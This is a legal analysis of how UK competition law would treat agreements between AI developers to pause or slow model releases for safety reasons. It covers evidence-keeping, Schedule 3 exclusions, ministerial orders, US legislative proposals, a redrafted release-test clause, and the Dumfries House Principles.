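### How narrow and how long the restriction is

A narrow restriction is easier to defend as indispensable and causes less loss if the defence fails. The drafter can narrow a restriction by having a specific test result trigger it, limiting it to the affected model or feature, and ending it when the developer fixes the fault. Developers should remain free to apply stricter tests and to advertise that they do.

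This leaves gaps in safety, because a test finds only the dangers that someone thought to test for, and a fixed end date may arrive before anyone understands the fault. A longer restriction with regular reviews would reduce these gaps, but the reviews would need to be able to end it. If the companies renewed a pause four times with the same two-line justification, a claimant would argue that safety was no longer the reason. That argument would be stronger if a developer had fixed the fault in March but waited to resume work until June, when its new data centre opened.

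Additional terms can also make a narrow restriction much riskier. Felstead warns against agreeing a minimum price for the safest models, even to pay for safety research, and against dividing the market so that one developer serves businesses and another serves consumers. A claimant could call either term ordinary price-fixing or market sharing, even though the developers might see it as a sensible way to fund or organise safety work.

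### What to record at the time

The developers have to prove the exemption, so they should collect the evidence before they sign. A useful file would describe the danger and the tests that revealed it, estimate the delay, and explain why milder measures would not work. It would also record what each company would have done alone, since this affects both the exemption and the amount of loss. Each company should write that part separately, because exchanging it would reveal the company's plans to its competitors.

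The file should also cover what happens afterwards, including false alarms. If the test stops ten models and eight turn out to be harmless, the members need to know so that they can change the test. A claimant would use the figure, but a record that the members noticed and corrected the problem would be better evidence than no record.

Engineers who know that the Tribunal may read their records may describe faults more vaguely or not report them, which would defeat the purpose of sharing incidents. Companies can reduce this risk by asking engineers to describe faults frankly and leave out commercial speculation. Moving sensitive conversations to disappearing messages would be a mistake, because the Tribunal can draw unfavourable conclusions from missing documents. Inviting a lawyer to a safety meeting does not make its minutes confidential legal advice.

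A company's file is poor if all its safety documents date from after the first complaint, or if its minutes contain the same paragraph as another company's. The company would also find it hard to explain a board paper that listed savings as a benefit of a slower training schedule if the official reason for the slowdown was a biological threat.

### Legal cover

**Consulting the CMA** may protect the developers from a fine, but it does not prevent a damages claim. The developers should consult before they sign, mainly because officials may object to a term while it can still be changed. If the developers went ahead despite an objection, a claimant could use it as evidence against them.

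**A legal duty** gives much stronger protection. Schedule 3 to the Competition Act 1998 excludes an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition to the extent that the parties made it to comply with a legal requirement. A private claim would fail for that part of the agreement but could continue over the rest. If Parliament required every new model to pass a safety test, developers could agree on the steps needed to comply. A claimant could still challenge a further three-month wait that the developers added themselves.

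Under Schedule 3, the requirement must have legal effect in the UK, so neither the White House commitments nor an American statute would count. Companies that an American statute forced to stop could still argue that the statute, not an agreement, had caused the delay.

The UK had no general law of this kind in early December 2026. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the UK's G20 presidency to press for international "guardrails" on AI. He has warned that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. Even if governments agreed on guardrails, developers could not rely on them in the Tribunal until they became part of UK law.

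**A ministerial exclusion order** is the third route. The same schedule lets the Secretary of State exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as ministers did for supermarkets in 2020. Claims under the prohibition would then fail for anything the order covered. An order can also apply retrospectively, which could protect an agreement that developers had already made in an emergency.

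Developers would still have to stay within the order's terms. If it allowed them to delay a model that had failed a test, and they also discussed prices, a claimant could sue over the prices. The order also wouldn't protect them in American courts. Claimants could use a request for an order as evidence, much as the *Buist* plaintiffs rely on Amodei's call for a waiver. Companies would be in a much better position if they made the request and waited for an answer before starting to slow down.

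### Competing proposals from the United States

American writers disagree about whether the law should change before AI companies cooperate more closely. Felstead thinks most joint safety work is probably lawful already, but proposes new legislation and official guidance to reassure companies.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for some joint ventures but does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception that would extend it to safety pauses that companies agree through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

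Another proposal would copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies exchange information about threats without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance about the risks of advanced AI models. Under its draft, the authorities could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead also wants new guidelines, with a safe harbour for joint safety research, to replace the ones withdrawn in 2024.

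Hanley and Rao reject an exemption. They offer their structure for safety talks as an interim measure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They agree with Felstead that companies should be able to talk about safety, but do not want to give them immunity first.

Hanley and Rao's approach is closer to the current position in Britain, where drafters have no exemption to rely on. Felstead's three conditions for a pause are still useful without a new statute, because an agreement that is transparent, ends on a fixed date and allows independent review would also be easier to defend under section 9.

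### Redrafting an agreed slowdown

The sample slowdown clause forbids every party to train or release a model more capable than its current best for twelve months. It needs no evidence of danger and offers no way out. A redraft might read as follows:

1. "Before releasing a new model, each party will have an independent laboratory test it for the dangers in Annex A."
2. "A party whose model fails will not release the version that failed for 30 days, or until it fixes the fault if that is sooner. An independent panel may extend this period to 90 days in total, with written reasons."
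3. "The laboratory will tell the other parties what the fault is and how to test for it. It will not identify the developer or disclose any release date."
4. "Each party will decide for itself how to respond to that information."
5. "Any party may train any model, release a version without the dangerous feature, apply stricter tests, or leave on 30 days' notice."
6. "Any developer may join or use the tests on the same terms. This agreement ends after twelve months."

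The result is closer to a common release test than to a slowdown, so a claimant would find it harder to show a restriction by object. The second clause still restricts competition, and the parties would have to justify both the test and the 90 days. They would also need to monitor the panel, because its written reasons would soon look like a formality if it extended every delay to the maximum.

The possible loss is much smaller. Suppose the original slowdown cost five million subscribers, each paying £20 a month, an average of 5% of the value of their subscriptions for twelve months. Their total loss would be £60 million. Now suppose that under the redraft one developer, with two million of those subscribers, holds back a model for two months longer than it would have done alone. At the same 5%, the loss would be £4 million, far less than a collective claim usually costs to run. (These figures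 are invented.)

But the redraft no longer slows AI development as a whole. Developers can keep training more capable models and using them internally, and after 90 days one of them could release a model that had failed its test. The agreement would then rely on publicity, customers and regulators to discourage the release.

Someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of the race would find this a poor substitute. Redrafting cannot solve that problem, because an agreement to make all the leading developers slow down together works by restricting competition. Without a legal duty or a ministerial order, developers who want that result run a substantial risk of losing in the Tribunal.

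### Whether the Dumfries House Principles restrict competition

The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026. They followed a meeting that King Charles had called at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), staff of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI helped to develop the principles, along with officials, academics and people from charities.

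Accounts differ on whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites a report that none formally signed, in which royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support". The Foundation's announcement mentions contributors but no signatures. Whether they signed matters less than what the text contains, because a voluntary understanding can be enough for an infringement.

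Most of the ten principles are too general to restrict anyone. For example, they describe AI as an engine of progress and support fulfilling work and wider access to education. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, explains that the Foundation sees them as values and limits for judging choices, not as a system of regulation.

The principle closest to a slowdown is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". It sets no delay, capability limit or test, so a competitor could not use it to predict when another company would release a model. A claimant would have to find those details elsewhere.

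Another principle calls for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Developers can compete to do this better, and they remain free to exceed a common minimum, unlike the companies in the car emissions case. The principle that benefits and burdens should be shared fairly would become risky only if companies used it to agree on prices or discounts.

The more detailed guidance under the principles comes closer to product decisions. According to Thesis9, which relies on Politico, the guidance is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. If suppliers jointly refused to sell any system without human review, customers might pay more or lose a fully automated option. Under the guidance as reported, though, each company decides what to offer. The guidance also includes a warning that data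 centres built without community engagement may not be sustainable, but that is not an agreement to build fewer of them.

Hassabis went further at the launch. LaCasse quotes him as saying that developers should not build AI as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". A joint promise not to build fully autonomous systems could well be a restriction on technical development. But Hassabis was giving his own view, and the Foundation says the principles do not settle AI's "ultimate form".

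None of the published commitments therefore appears to restrict competition. A claim based on the principles alone would probably fail, even if every company named had signed them.

The confidential talks that produced them carry more risk. They brought competing developers together with important suppliers of chips and computing power. The first meeting took place five days after Amodei's essay and one day before the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, so a claimant would certainly include it in the timeline. The King later spoke of robust debate and occasional disagreement, and a claimant would want to know whether anyone had proposed something more specific. Notes of the talks could still be used in court, because the Tribunal can order parties and non-parties to disclose confidential documents.

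Companies are less likely to make a secret pact to slow down in the main sessions, where officials, academics and charities are present. They would find it harder to account for private conversations between their representatives. The Foundation plans to keep supporting international work on AI, so companies that attend further meetings should ask for an agenda in advance, keep their own notes and leave if anyone raises release dates. If three of them delayed models shortly after such a meeting and each cited prudence, their notes could help show that they had decided separately.
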